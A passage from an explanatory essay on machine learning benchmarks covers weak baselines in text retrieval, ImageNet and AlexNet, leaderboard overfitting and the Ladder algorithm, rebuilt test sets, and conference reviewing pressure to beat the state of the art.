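Timothy Armstrong and three colleagues at the University of Melbourne checked whether the improvements reported every year in text retrieval papers meant that the field was improving. For *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009), they gathered published results on the TREC collections, which gave them a fixed point of comparison. The results came from papers at SIGIR from 1998 to 2008 and CIKM from 2004 to 2008. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, many of them statistically significant.

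For each experiment, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues compared the baseline and the new score with those of the systems that had taken part in TREC when the collection was new. The baselines were generally weak, and often worse than the median TREC system. Only a handful of the new methods beat the best automatic system from the original event, and scores showed no upward trend over the decade. In a companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, they concluded that ten years of development had apparently not led to better systems.

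This can happen even when every reported number is correct, as an invented example shows. Suppose the best system at the original event scored 0.30. Ten research groups each start from a simple system that scores 0.20, add a new idea, and reach 0.22. Each can truthfully report a gain of 10%, and each gain may be statistically significant. If the gains built on one another, the tenth system would score about 0.52. But every group started from 0.20, so after ten papers the best score is still 0.30. Armstrong and colleagues also combined known improvements in one system and found that the gains only sometimes added up.

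A weak baseline is sometimes justified. Hooker had used a plain program on purpose, because it made the effect of one idea easier to see. An author who does the same in text retrieval may learn something about the idea, but has not shown that the idea would improve a good system, which may already get the same benefit in another way.

The TREC collections may also have hidden some progress, because later systems got no credit for finding documents that NIST's assessors had never read. That could flatten the trend, but it does not explain why so many authors chose baselines below the median. The finding covers only searches in fixed collections of documents, so it does not show that commercial search engines had stood still. Within those collections, it is strong evidence that a long series of significant wins can leave the best score unchanged. From 2017, researchers returned to the question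 by tuning the baselines themselves.

### Results that stay inside machine learning

Even if the scores had risen, people outside the field would still have had to use the results for them to matter. Kiri Wagstaff of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory complained in *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) that this seldom happened. Researchers had spent years competing to classify the irises and mushrooms in the UCI archive, with no visible effect on the study of plants or fungi. Among the 2011 ICML conference papers with experiments, Wagstaff found that more than a third used data from the archive and almost none explained what the results meant for the field the data came from.

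Without that explanation, a reader cannot tell whether a score is good. An accuracy of 80% might be enough for identifying irises, but it is too low for deciding which mushrooms are safe to eat. In Holte's table, the one-question rule for mushrooms looks nearly as good as the full tree, at 98.4% against 100%. That difference is 16 mistakes in every 1,000 mushrooms, and some of those would be poisonous mushrooms classified as edible.

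Wagstaff wanted researchers to interpret their results with people who knew the field and persuade them to use the method. She suggested aiming for effects that outsiders would recognise, such as a life saved because of a program's diagnosis, or $100 million saved through better decisions. This is too much to ask of every paper, since a general method may turn out to be most useful years later in a field its inventor never considered. But somebody has to apply it there, and a researcher who only reported a score and went on to the next method had given a botanist or a doctor no reason to try.

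## From 2009: ImageNet and the reuse of one test set

In 2012, Wagstaff complained that benchmark results seldom mattered outside machine learning. That same year, a neural network won an image-recognition contest by almost ten percentage points. Within a year, most competitors were using the same kind of network.

The contest grew out of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Jia Deng and colleagues presented in 2009. By 2014 it held more than 14 million photographs, which paid workers on the internet had helped to sort under almost 22,000 nouns. The yearly contest began in 2010 and used 1,000 of these categories. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how it worked:

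1. Every team got the same 1.2 million training photographs, each with one label, such as "red fox" or "water bottle".
2. The organisers collected new photographs for the test, 100,000 of them in 2012, and published them without labels.
3. For each test photograph, a program could name up to five categories. The answer counted as an error only if the label was not among them, because a photograph often shows several things but has only one label.
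4. The teams sent their answers to the organisers' server and learned the results at the end of the contest.

Unlike the teams in the DARPA speech tests, these teams could not score their own output.

### A lead of almost ten points

These were the errors of the five best teams in 2012. Only three of them entered the second task, in which the program also had to draw a box around the object.

| Team | Naming the object | Naming and locating it |
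|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 16.4% | 34.2% |
| Tokyo | 26.2% | 53.6% |
| Oxford | 27.0% | 50.0% |
| Xerox and INRIA | 27.1% | |
| Amsterdam | 29.6% | |

The Toronto team was Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. Their program, later known as AlexNet, was a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters over a photograph, then slides further filters over the results, and so on through several layers. It learns all these filters from the training photographs. The leading rivals instead measured edges and colours using methods people had designed by hand, and trained a simpler program on those measurements. The Toronto network had 60 million adjustable numbers, and the team used graphics processors to make training it practical.

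Luck in the choice of test photographs could not explain the lead. When Russakovsky and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from the test photographs, Toronto's error stayed between 16.0% and 16.8% in 99.9% of the samples, and Tokyo's between 25.7% and 26.7%. Unequal tuning was also an unlikely explanation. Each rival team wanted to win with its own program, and three of those teams finished within a percentage point of one another. The best error in 2011, on a slightly different set of categories, was 25.8%, so another year of work on the older methods had brought almost no improvement.

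Toronto also entered a version trained on additional ImageNet photographs, which had an error of 15.3%. The fair comparison with the other teams uses the 16.4% version, which was trained on the same photographs as their systems.

The result for locating objects made a fluke even less likely. Toronto won that task by almost 16 points, although the organisers considered its method for placing the boxes weaker than its rivals' methods.

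The best evidence came a year later, when other people used the idea. The vast majority of entries in 2013 were deep convolutional networks, and 9 of the 18 teams in the naming task had a lower error than Toronto's 16.4%. Oxford's error fell from 27.0% to 15.2% and Amsterdam's from 29.6% to 14.3%. A method that was no better than the old ones would almost never produce this pattern, so the likelihood ratio was very large. But the contest didn't show how much of the gain came from the network's size, the training techniques or the faster hardware. Later researchers had to test the parts of such networks separately to find out.

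The winning error rate kept falling, to 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a trained person gets about 5% wrong on the same task. The organisers retired the naming contest in 2017, when the winner reached 2.25%.

### Why a test set might wear out

The results in most ImageNet papers never went through the contest server. Researchers tuned their programs on a separate set of 50,000 photographs, whose labels anyone could download, and reported their scores on that same set. They did the same with CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with 10,000 tiny test images of frogs, trucks, ships and other things. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) notes that it was the second most common dataset at the 2017 NeurIPS conference. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has studied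 test reuse since the mid-2010s, cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 scores. Each of those papers may have required hundreds of runs.

Salzberg had warned that every adjustment counts as another test. If thousands of researchers keep whatever changes raise their scores on the same 10,000 images, their programs may get better on those images without getting better on others. Researchers call this overfitting to the test set.

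How serious the danger is depends on when people choose their models, as researchers call trained programs. Suppose someone fixes one model before seeing any test results, and the n test examples are a random sample of the cases that matter. The score then differs from the model's true accuracy only through the luck of the sample. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the probability that the difference exceeds some amount ε to 2·exp(−2ε²n). For k models, the probability that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most k times as large. Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

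ε = √(ln(2k ÷ 0.05) ÷ 2n)

With 10,000 test examples, this error is 1.4 points for one model, 2.3 points for a thousand and 3.0 points for a million. It grows so slowly because large deviations are extremely rare, so allowing a slightly larger error covers many more models. If researchers fixed all their models in advance, they could keep using CIFAR-10 almost indefinitely.

In practice they choose each model after seeing how earlier ones scored. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how badly this can go. In their example, the hidden labels are yes or no, and a contestant who has never looked at the test examples does the following:

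1. Submit k lists of random answers. Each scores about 50%, some a little more and some a little less.
2. Throw away the lists that scored below 50%.
3. For each test example, give the answer that most of the remaining lists gave.

Each remaining list matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 10,000 test examples and 1,000 random lists, a rough calculation gives a final score of about 57%. The true accuracy is 50%, so the score is seven points too high, compared with the limit of 2.3 points given by the formula for models fixed in advance. The error in this worst case grows like √(k/n), so four times as many lists would roughly double it. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a contest with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. The public score rose quickly, but the final answers matched only about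 half of the other 8,000 labels.

Nobody writes a paper this way on purpose, but an author who keeps only the changes that raised the test score uses the scores similarly, and so does the next author, who starts from that paper.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy for contests is to tell the contestants less. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works like this:

1. The leaderboard stores the best score so far.
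2. When a new submission arrives, the server computes its score on the hidden labels.
3. If the new score beats the stored one by more than a fixed margin, the server publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin, and stores it as the new best.
4. Otherwise the server shows the old best score again.

The random lists are now nearly useless, because the contestant no longer learns which of them were slightly better than chance. If the margin is one point, the published score can change at most about 100 times, however many submissions arrive. That leaves relatively few possible histories of the contest. Blum and Hardt could therefore count every model that might appear in any of them and apply the formula for models fixed in advance to the whole collection. The largest error of the leaderboard then grows no faster than

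(ln(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3)

times a constant. The number of submissions matters only through its logarithm, as it does for models fixed in advance. The guarantee is still weaker than for fixed models, because the error shrinks with the cube root of n and not the square root. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the exponent from 1/3 to 0.4 by adding randomness.

Blum and Hardt also tried a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, using 1,785 submissions to a real photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. It produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own scoring, differing only by a place or two among the top ten. Those differences meant little, because when Blum and Hardt compared the leading submission with the next nine on fresh data, correcting for the number of tests, only two were significantly different from it.

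*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) analyzes a weakness in the Ladder. A contestant with many accounts gets separate feedback through each, and the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Blum and Hardt thought that researchers might be following something like the Ladder without knowing it. If authors use the test set only to check whether a new model is well above the best earlier one, and ignore all other results, they learn little about the labels. This is plausible for published results, since a paper usually needs a win, but less plausible for work before publication, because an author who has downloaded the labels sees every score, however small the change. The theory was therefore consistent with either severe or slight overfitting, and researchers had to measure how much there was.

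### Building the tests again

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the same large collection its creators had used, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs on the Flickr website from about the same years as the originals, and had paid workers check them with nearly the same instructions. This gave them 10,000 new test photographs. They then ran existing models, from methods older than AlexNet to the best of 2018, on the new test sets.

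Every model did worse. These are some of the accuracies when a model gets only one guess:

| Model | Original test | New test | Rank, original and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1, 3 |
| ImageNet: NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4, 1 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21, 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64, 64 |
| CIFAR-10: AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1, 1 |
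| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16, 14 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31, 31 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 photographs, chance accounts for about one point. Even with five guesses per photograph, the best ImageNet model fell from 96% to 90%, a drop that Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress.

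The results did not fit the obvious explanation, overfitting. If later models had owed their gains to tuning on the old images, those gains would have shrunk on new ones. Instead the gains grew, and the order of the models hardly changed. A model that was one point better on the original CIFAR-10 test was about 1.7 points better on the new one, and on ImageNet the figure was 1.1.

Recht and colleagues therefore blamed the photographs, and showed how much the scores depended on the way people had picked them. Several workers had judged whether each candidate photograph showed, say, a red fox. The researchers used the same pool to build three test sets that differed in how many workers, on average, had accepted each photograph.

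| Workers who accepted the average photograph | Change from the original accuracy |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets had correct labels, yet accuracy varied by 14 points between them, about as much as it varied among all the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. Labelling choices can evidently change a score by more than ten points, but whether they caused this particular drop is less certain. The set with the drop of almost 12 points was the one whose acceptance rate among workers was closest to the original photographs' 71%, so the new photographs must have been harder in some way that the acceptance rate doesn't reflect.

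An invented model in the same paper shows how harder photographs can lower every score and leave the ranking alone. Suppose that each photograph has a difficulty and each program a skill s. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, a program's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) ÷ √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1. A harder test has a larger μ, which lowers the accuracy of every program, but the one with the larger s still comes first. Recht and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. It also suggests where rankings would fail, because it gives every program a single skill. If one program is better at birds and another at furniture, a test with more furniture can reverse their order.

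Their experiment could not rule out one kind of overfitting. If tuning on the test set had raised every model's score by about the same amount, all scores would fall by a similar amount on the new test set and the ranking would not change. Ruling this out requires a second test set from the same random draw as the first.

### Kaggle's second test set

Kaggle had been creating such pairs for years. It randomly divides each contest's test examples into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public score after every submission, but the private scores, which decide the winner, stay hidden until the contest ends. If contestants overfit to the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

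*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It looked most closely at 34 contests scored by plain accuracy. In 33 of them, the two scores rose together and stayed nearly equal. The exception was a contest on recognising surfaces from robot data, whose organisers confirmed that they had not properly randomised the split of examples.

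Overfitting should be worst among the leaders, so the researchers also examined the top 10% of submissions. Two more contests then showed signs of overfitting. One had a public test of only 90 examples, and the other had about 4,000 recordings from just seven people. In the largest contests, which had up to 35,000 submissions, the typical gap was at most about one point.

The contests showed some sign of adaptation. In most of the four biggest, the gaps between the two scores were larger than chance predicts. The leading submissions departed furthest from chance, and each team's first submission departed least. But with more than 100,000 test examples, even a tiny gap is statistically significant, and Roelofs and colleagues concluded that the effect usually amounted to less than one point of accuracy.

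This makes a constant drop from overfitting a poor explanation for the 11 points lost on ImageNet. The comparison is imperfect, because Kaggle limits how often contestants can submit, and they know a hidden test will decide the prize, which gives them a reason not to chase the public score. Neither restraint applies to an author who tunes on the public ImageNet labels.

### Why the damage was small

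This may be partly because most models make the same mistakes. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that both were right or both were wrong on 85% of the photographs. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 62%.

Choosing the best of many models overfits the test set more when the models differ from one another. A researcher who tries 1,000 unrelated models will find one that happens to suit the test photographs. If the 1,000 models are nearly identical, photographs that happen to suit one will suit them all, and the highest score will be only slightly above the rest.

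Mania and colleagues derived a guarantee from this similarity. By the usual calculation, with 50,000 photographs and models of average accuracy, researchers can test about 257,000 models fixed in advance and expect every score to be within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for the similarity roughly quadruples that number. The guarantee for models chosen after seeing earlier scores requires stronger assumptions about how similar the models are, so it explains less of what happened in practice. Mania and colleagues expected the full explanation to include other causes, such as researchers' Ladder-like habits and the large number of categories, which makes it harder to learn the labels from a score.

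The kind of comparison Salzberg recommended also works better when two models make similar mistakes, because there are fewer photographs that only one of them gets right. In the invented bird table, a lead of eight photographs would be better evidence if there were 50 such photographs than if there were 150.

### Rankings on unfamiliar data

Recht and colleagues had kept the new photographs as similar to the old ones as possible. In 2024 Salaudeen and Hardt instead made a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could. Their dataset, ImageNot, is the same size but filled with noisy material from the web. They trained six well-known types of network on it from scratch, each of which had improved on earlier results on ImageNet. The networks ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adds that the gains from one method to the next were similar in size.

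This is better evidence about the methods than a new test of finished models could be. A finished ImageNet model that does well on new pictures of foxes may only have learned to recognize foxes. When a type of network wins again after learning different things from different pictures, the advantage must lie in the method, at least for tasks of this kind. That supports the fourth step of Qiu's ladder, the claim that a gain survives a change of conditions. But the six methods were all famous successes with large gaps between them, so the result doesn't show how often the gain in an ordinary paper would survive the same change.

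Hardt bases a general view of benchmarks on the contrast between rankings and scores. His book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, appeared online in 2025, and Princeton University Press publishes the 2026 print edition. Standard statistical advice was to keep test sets locked away, but researchers put them on the internet. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In an essay for the Max Planck Institute, he argues that accuracies do not carry over even between similar datasets, while rankings do to a surprising degree, and concludes that rankings are "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks. He limits this conclusion to the ImageNet era, since developers train language models on different and often unknown data, which may include the test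 questions.

On this view, the 82.9% in the table of ImageNet results applies only to one set of photographs, and the useful finding is that PNASNet beats ResNet-152. Comparisons with people are affected most. The best program's error on the rebuilt test was 10%, so an error of 4% on the original test doesn't establish that a program is better than a person with 5%. The new photographs might be harder for people too, though in a check on CIFAR-10, people did about equally well on the original images and on the new ones that were hardest for programs.

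However, rankings are less reliable when models have similar scores. The 66 ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy, and their order was stable mostly between models several points apart. PNASNet's 0.4-point lead over NASNet disappeared on the new photographs, and NASNet moved from fourth place to first. Many papers claim leads of about that size, but the rebuilt test cannot confirm or refute them because each new score is uncertain by about one point.

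ImageNet's labels become a problem when comparing the best models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* cites an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet photographs have more than one reasonable label. In its example, a model is given a photograph of a dog sitting on a street and answers with two kinds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign. All five are plausible, but the contest counts them as an error. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), researchers labelled the test photographs again and allowed several correct answers. Among the weaker half of the models, a better ImageNet score reliably meant a better score on the new labels, but the link was weaker among the best models. Several of the best models agreed with the new labels more often than the original ImageNet labels did. A model can raise its score on such a benchmark by matching the habits of the people who labelled the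 photographs.

The re-tests also don't correct for unequal tuning. Recht and colleagues ran the published models unchanged on new photographs. If a model had beaten a baseline because the baseline was poorly tuned, the baseline would lose again on the new photographs, and the ranking would look stable.

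## From 2016: how winning became a condition of publication

AlexNet's success drew researchers into machine learning faster than the field could find reviewers for their papers. In most sciences, conferences are mainly for talks, but the leading computing conferences publish finished papers, and an acceptance there can count for more than a journal article. ICML (2026) reports that 2,429 people attended its 2017 meeting. By the opening day of its 2026 meeting in Seoul, 20,456 people had registered to attend in person and another 2,333 to watch online.

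Submissions have grown steeply too. An online thread, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*, lists the numbers up to 2025, and *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the conference's chairs, gives those for 2026.

| ICML | Submitted | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5,513 | 1,184 | 21.5% |
| 2022 | 5,630 | 1,235 | 21.9% |
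| 2023 | 6,538 | 1,827 | 27.9% |
| 2024 | 9,473 | 2,610 | 27.5% |
| 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% |
| 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |

The 2026 figures include 743 position papers, which argue for a view instead of presenting new results. The main track alone received 23,918 papers, about twice the previous year's total. NeurIPS is similar in size. Its main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

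### What a reviewer has time to check

ICML had 17,886 reviewers in 2026. If every paper needs three reviews, each reviewer has to read about four papers, usually on top of a full-time job. The 1,728 area chairs, who managed the reviews and recommended decisions, had about 14 papers each. *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* describes how one of them, Mao, was assigned 16, more than at any earlier conference, and had to give up weekends to handle them.

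Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that each paper submitted to ICML must have a qualified author nominated to review other papers. This rule keeps the number of reviewers in step with the number of papers, but it cannot supply experienced reviewers at the same rate. Su and Su write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of good reviewers has grown much more slowly than the number of submissions.

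An author therefore can't count on a reviewer who knows the problem well. A specialist might see that an idea is interesting even though the program came second. A reviewer from another specialty, with an evening to spend on the paper, can see at once from the results table whether the program came first. But that reviewer would have to rerun the experiments to find out whether the authors tuned the baselines fairly, which may take weeks and a lot of hardware.

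Reviewers also miss mistakes that they could find by reading. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a large machine learning conference in which researchers planted a flaw in a paper, and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. That was a single experiment, and some flaws are easier to spot than others. Still, if reviewers rarely catch errors in a paper's argument, its benchmark score carries more weight in the decision to publish it.

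Some reviewers went further and treated the lack of a win as a reason to reject a paper. Anna Rogers, a researcher in language processing, opened an essay on this habit with a tweet about a three-line review from the EMNLP conference in 2019. The reviewer said the paper's main weakness was that its results "do not beat the state of the art models". Rogers blamed careless reviewing, the large number of papers and the glorification of benchmarks.

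### A pressure that some fields do not feel

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer scientists about rankings of language models. All three who worked on language processing reported that reviewers expected a comparison with the best current models, and one called this "a tradition". The two who worked on human-computer interaction and the two who worked on computer systems and privacy felt no such pressure. One of the human-computer interaction researchers said their field accepts papers that use older models. In computer systems and privacy, a researcher can get a paper accepted by proving that a system leaks no more than a stated amount of information.

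Only eight people took part, most of them doctoral students. Sadeghi and colleagues recruited them through one Canadian university and personal contacts, so they do not claim that the pattern holds generally. Expecting a paper to compare its system with others is also a weaker demand than requiring it to win. But one participant reported a demand that was harder to meet, when reviewers asked why the work did not use a larger model, which a university budget could not pay for.

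The contrast between fields suggests that growth in submissions alone does not lead reviewers to demand winning results. Submissions to CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, rose from 3,182 in 2023 to 6,730 in 2026, and its reviewers are presumably busy too. Language processing also has benchmarks that nearly everyone in the field accepts, and an overworked reviewer can rely on a score only if the field has agreed on how to measure it.

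### When every published paper has won

Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025) point out in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers* that if a paper must show that its system beats others to be published, every published paper will show this, so it will no longer distinguish one paper from another.

How bad this is depends on what authors do after a loss. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 new methods were better than the ones they replaced. Each better method had a 90% chance of a reported win, and each of the others had a 60% chance. This time, authors who lose can try again with other settings or another benchmark, with the same chance of winning as before.

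| Attempts allowed | Better methods with a win | Other methods with a win | Share of winners that are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 420 | 39% |
| 2 | 297 | 588 | 34% |
| 3 | 300 | 655 | 31% |

Since 30% of the methods were better to begin with, a win after up to three attempts is almost no evidence that a method is better. Real attempts are less independent than these, because a method that failed on one benchmark is more likely to fail on a similar one, so the value of a win as evidence would probably decline more slowly. But authors have a strong incentive to try again. At ICML 2026, 18,109 papers were rejected or withdrawn, and many of their authors could submit to another conference within months.

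The tables have also grown, which gives each paper more chances to report a win. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis counted the experimental results in the tables of the 50 most cited papers in computational linguistics for each year from 2014 to 2023, and found that the counts rose markedly. Three quarters of the recent papers had between 100 and 300 results, and some of the others had as many as 1,000.

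The demand for wins also influences which problems people choose. *I dont like leaderboards*, a 2022 blog post by Reiter, who researches programs that write text, gives the example of WeatherGov, a collection of weather forecasts. In many papers, researchers competed to generate its forecasts from weather data. But a program with hand-written rules had produced those forecasts in the first place. Nobody who needed forecasts would have used even the best possible neural network, because it would only have imitated a simpler program that already existed.

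Reiter worries more about the work that people leave undone because no leaderboard rewards it. Hardly anyone studied what users wanted from a text-writing program, or how to keep one working as the world changed. One of the language researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed avoided the competition by looking for small areas where the leading models did badly and working there.

The number of papers can become a goal too. ICML's chairs complain of "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many submissions with small variations on one theme. Since 2026, the conference has required authors who submit several related papers to cite and discuss each of them in the others, and it may reject all their papers if they don't. A results table makes this slicing easier, because each variation can win in its own column.

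### Four faults in the writing

Lipton and Steinhardt's 2018 essay names four faults in how machine learning papers explain their results. They thought a strong result could excuse a weak argument. An author whose method beat the others may feel free to add an unsupported explanation of why it won, and a reviewer may feel unable to reject the paper for that.

The first fault is to present speculation as explanation, as the inventors of batch normalization did with "internal covariate shift". A guess about why a method works is useful if the author labels it as a guess, because others can then test it.

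Authors also fail to trace a gain to its source. A paper may introduce four changes at once and report only their combined effect, even though one of them produced nearly all of it. Lipton and Steinhardt mention a series of improvements to language models that came mostly from better hyperparameter tuning, not from the new designs that had been credited. The requirement to win directly discourages ablations, which take time and computing power and may show that the part reviewers would find most original does nothing.

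The third fault, which they call "mathiness", is mathematics that impresses readers without clarifying anything. Their example is Adam, a widely used procedure for adjusting a neural network during training. The paper that introduced it included a theorem that Adam reaches the best solution on convex problems, which are shaped like a single valley, so that every downhill path leads to the lowest point. Neural networks don't have this simple shape, so the theorem had little bearing on the paper's intended use of Adam. Other researchers later found an error in the proof, but Adam still worked well in practice, and few of its users had relied on the theorem. Lipton and Steinhardt also cite a theoretical passage in a paper that Steinhardt co-wrote.

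The last is the misuse of words. Some authors give parts of a program names that suggest human thought, such as "thought vectors" for lists of numbers that represent sentences. Others give an existing technical term a new meaning. In signal processing, "deconvolution" means undoing a convolution, for instance to sharpen a blurred image. Many neural network papers used it for an operation that does not undo a convolution, so a reader who knew the older meaning would misunderstand how the network worked.

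Lipton and Steinhardt chose their examples and did not count how often each fault occurs. They show that respected papers contain these faults, but not how common the faults are in the thousands of papers that few people read.

### What authors think they have to mention

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues counted the qualities that authors praised in their own work, rather than mistakes. They went through the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 highly cited papers in their sample sentence by sentence, and recorded each quality presented as a merit. The final list had 59 such values. After performance, the most common included generalisation, efficiency, novelty and building on past work.

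They also graded each paper on how it connected its project to a need in society. Of the 100 papers, 68 mentioned no need, 17 named one without explaining how the work would serve it, 11 explained this in part, and 4 argued for a need rigorously. Only one paper discussed possible harm.

These grades measure what authors wrote, which may differ from why they did the research. Someone who hopes to help doctors may not say so because reviewers won't ask about it. A method for training any kind of network can also be useful even if it wasn't designed for a particular need. Many of the 100 papers came from 2008 and 2009, well before the rush of submissions. Only four of the 100 failed to stress performance, so the older papers must have stressed it almost as often as the newer ones. Authors already valued high scores then, and the growth in submissions probably made it harder to publish without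 one.

### What reviewers would use instead

Reviewers who ignore a paper's score have to judge it some other way, and the field has tried other ways. Church recalled that in the 1980s, reviewers of language research gave high grades to their own school of thought. In 1969, Pierce complained that researchers used glamour to get money. An error rate that other people can check is harder to invent than a good story about why an approach is promising.

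A score can also help an outsider. Most computer vision researchers had little interest in neural networks before 2012, and a reviewer who shared that opinion could have dismissed a paper about them as old-fashioned. The Toronto team's error rate, almost ten points below the next best, was much harder to dismiss, so the team did not have to persuade its rivals that the theory was attractive.

That argument is strongest when somebody else runs the test, as the ImageNet organisers did. Reiter trusts well-run shared tasks more than papers whose authors do their own scoring, because those authors can run a thousand variations and report the luckiest. A self-reported score is still harder to fake than a story, but much easier to fake than a score from an organised contest.

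Outsiders must also be able to afford to compete. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis compared the cost of training large language models with the research budgets of American universities in 2022. Training one such model cost about as much as a university near the top 15% spent on all its research in a year, and about a hundred times the median university's research budget. A small team can still win with a clever idea on a cheap benchmark, but where the record depends mainly on computing power, expecting papers to win excludes outsiders.

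### Advice to reviewers and new criteria

The main conferences no longer officially defend the demand that a paper beat the state of the art. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs ACL and EMNLP, gives its reviewers a list of poor reasons for criticising a paper, and failing to beat the state of the art is one of them. The association advises that state-of-the-art results are neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution, and that a paper may improve something else, such as efficiency or fairness.

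In 2026, NeurIPS reminds reviewers of ordinary papers that "originality does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method". New insight from evaluating existing methods can be enough. Theory papers need no experiments, and the purpose of a new algorithm in a theory paper "need not be to outperform state-of-the-art applied models or methods".

That sentence covers only papers that their authors have labelled as theory. NeurIPS (2026) introduced such labels this year and expects most authors to choose "General". For General papers, one question about significance is still whether the work addresses a difficult task better than earlier work did, though a paper can also count as significant by improving understanding.

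Two of the other labels address older complaints. A "Use-Inspired" paper must start from an existing need outside the NeurIPS community, which is close to what Wagstaff wanted in 2012. A "Negative Results" paper can report that something does not work. The conference's example is a 2016 paper by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues. It used experiments and theory to show that the usual explanations of why simpler models do well on new data could not account for the success of neural networks.

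Most failed attempts to beat a baseline would not qualify. A negative result has to be surprising, answer an important question and rest on deeper analysis than a disappointing experiment provides. These requirements spare readers thousands of dull failures, but they also mean the losing teams in Salzberg's example would still find it hard to publish.

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which opened in 2022, goes further. Its editors ask reviewers two main questions: whether accurate, convincing and clear evidence supports the paper's claims, and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. Reviewers are not supposed to reject a paper as insignificant because it sets no record. If the evidence is too weak, the authors can add more or claim less. The team with the bird program could report that its new module gained half a point, admit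 that the difference might be luck, and still publish if the result interested some readers. The same admission would put the paper at risk at a conference where reviewers expect a win.

Prize committees have time to read more closely than ordinary reviewers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* how the chairs cut 53 candidates to 22, mainly by quality, likely lasting value, breadth of interest and variety of topic. Two committee members then read each paper, and the whole committee of 11 discussed it. One of the two winning papers showed that some language models reasoned worse when they were free to produce words in any order, a supposed strength, because they skipped the most uncertain words. This is some evidence that senior researchers value explanation when they have time to look for it, though the committee gave awards or honourable mentions to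 only seven of the year's papers.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the advice changes ordinary decisions. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of abstracts with the phrase "state-of-the-art" fell most at ACL, out of the six conferences that Oh searched. The association's advice may have contributed, but many language researchers also moved in those years from building their own systems to studying large models that companies had built. The language researchers interviewed in 2026 still felt the pressure.

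A conference could find out with an experiment like the one ICML ran in 2026, when it randomly assigned some of its reviewers and papers to one of two policies on language models. One policy banned reviewers from using them, and the other allowed limited help with reading and polishing. Acceptance rates were almost the same, at 27.0% and 26.5%. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted that they had used a language model anyway, although the conference could reject their own papers as punishment. A reviewer who ignores the advice on state-of-the-art results runs much less risk, since an area chair can rarely tell whether a paper got a low grade for "limited significance" because it didn't beat other systems.

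## From 2017: repeating the comparisons with well-tuned baselines

Reviewers who suspect that researchers tuned their own method more carefully than its rivals have little time to check. Starting in 2017, several research groups did this by tuning the older rivals properly and comparing their scores with those of the published methods again.

Woods (2018), in *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML*, points out that presenting a win as research implies that the paper's innovation caused it. That causal claim is the third step on Qiu's ladder, and the new comparisons mostly tested it.

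### How unequal tuning produces a win

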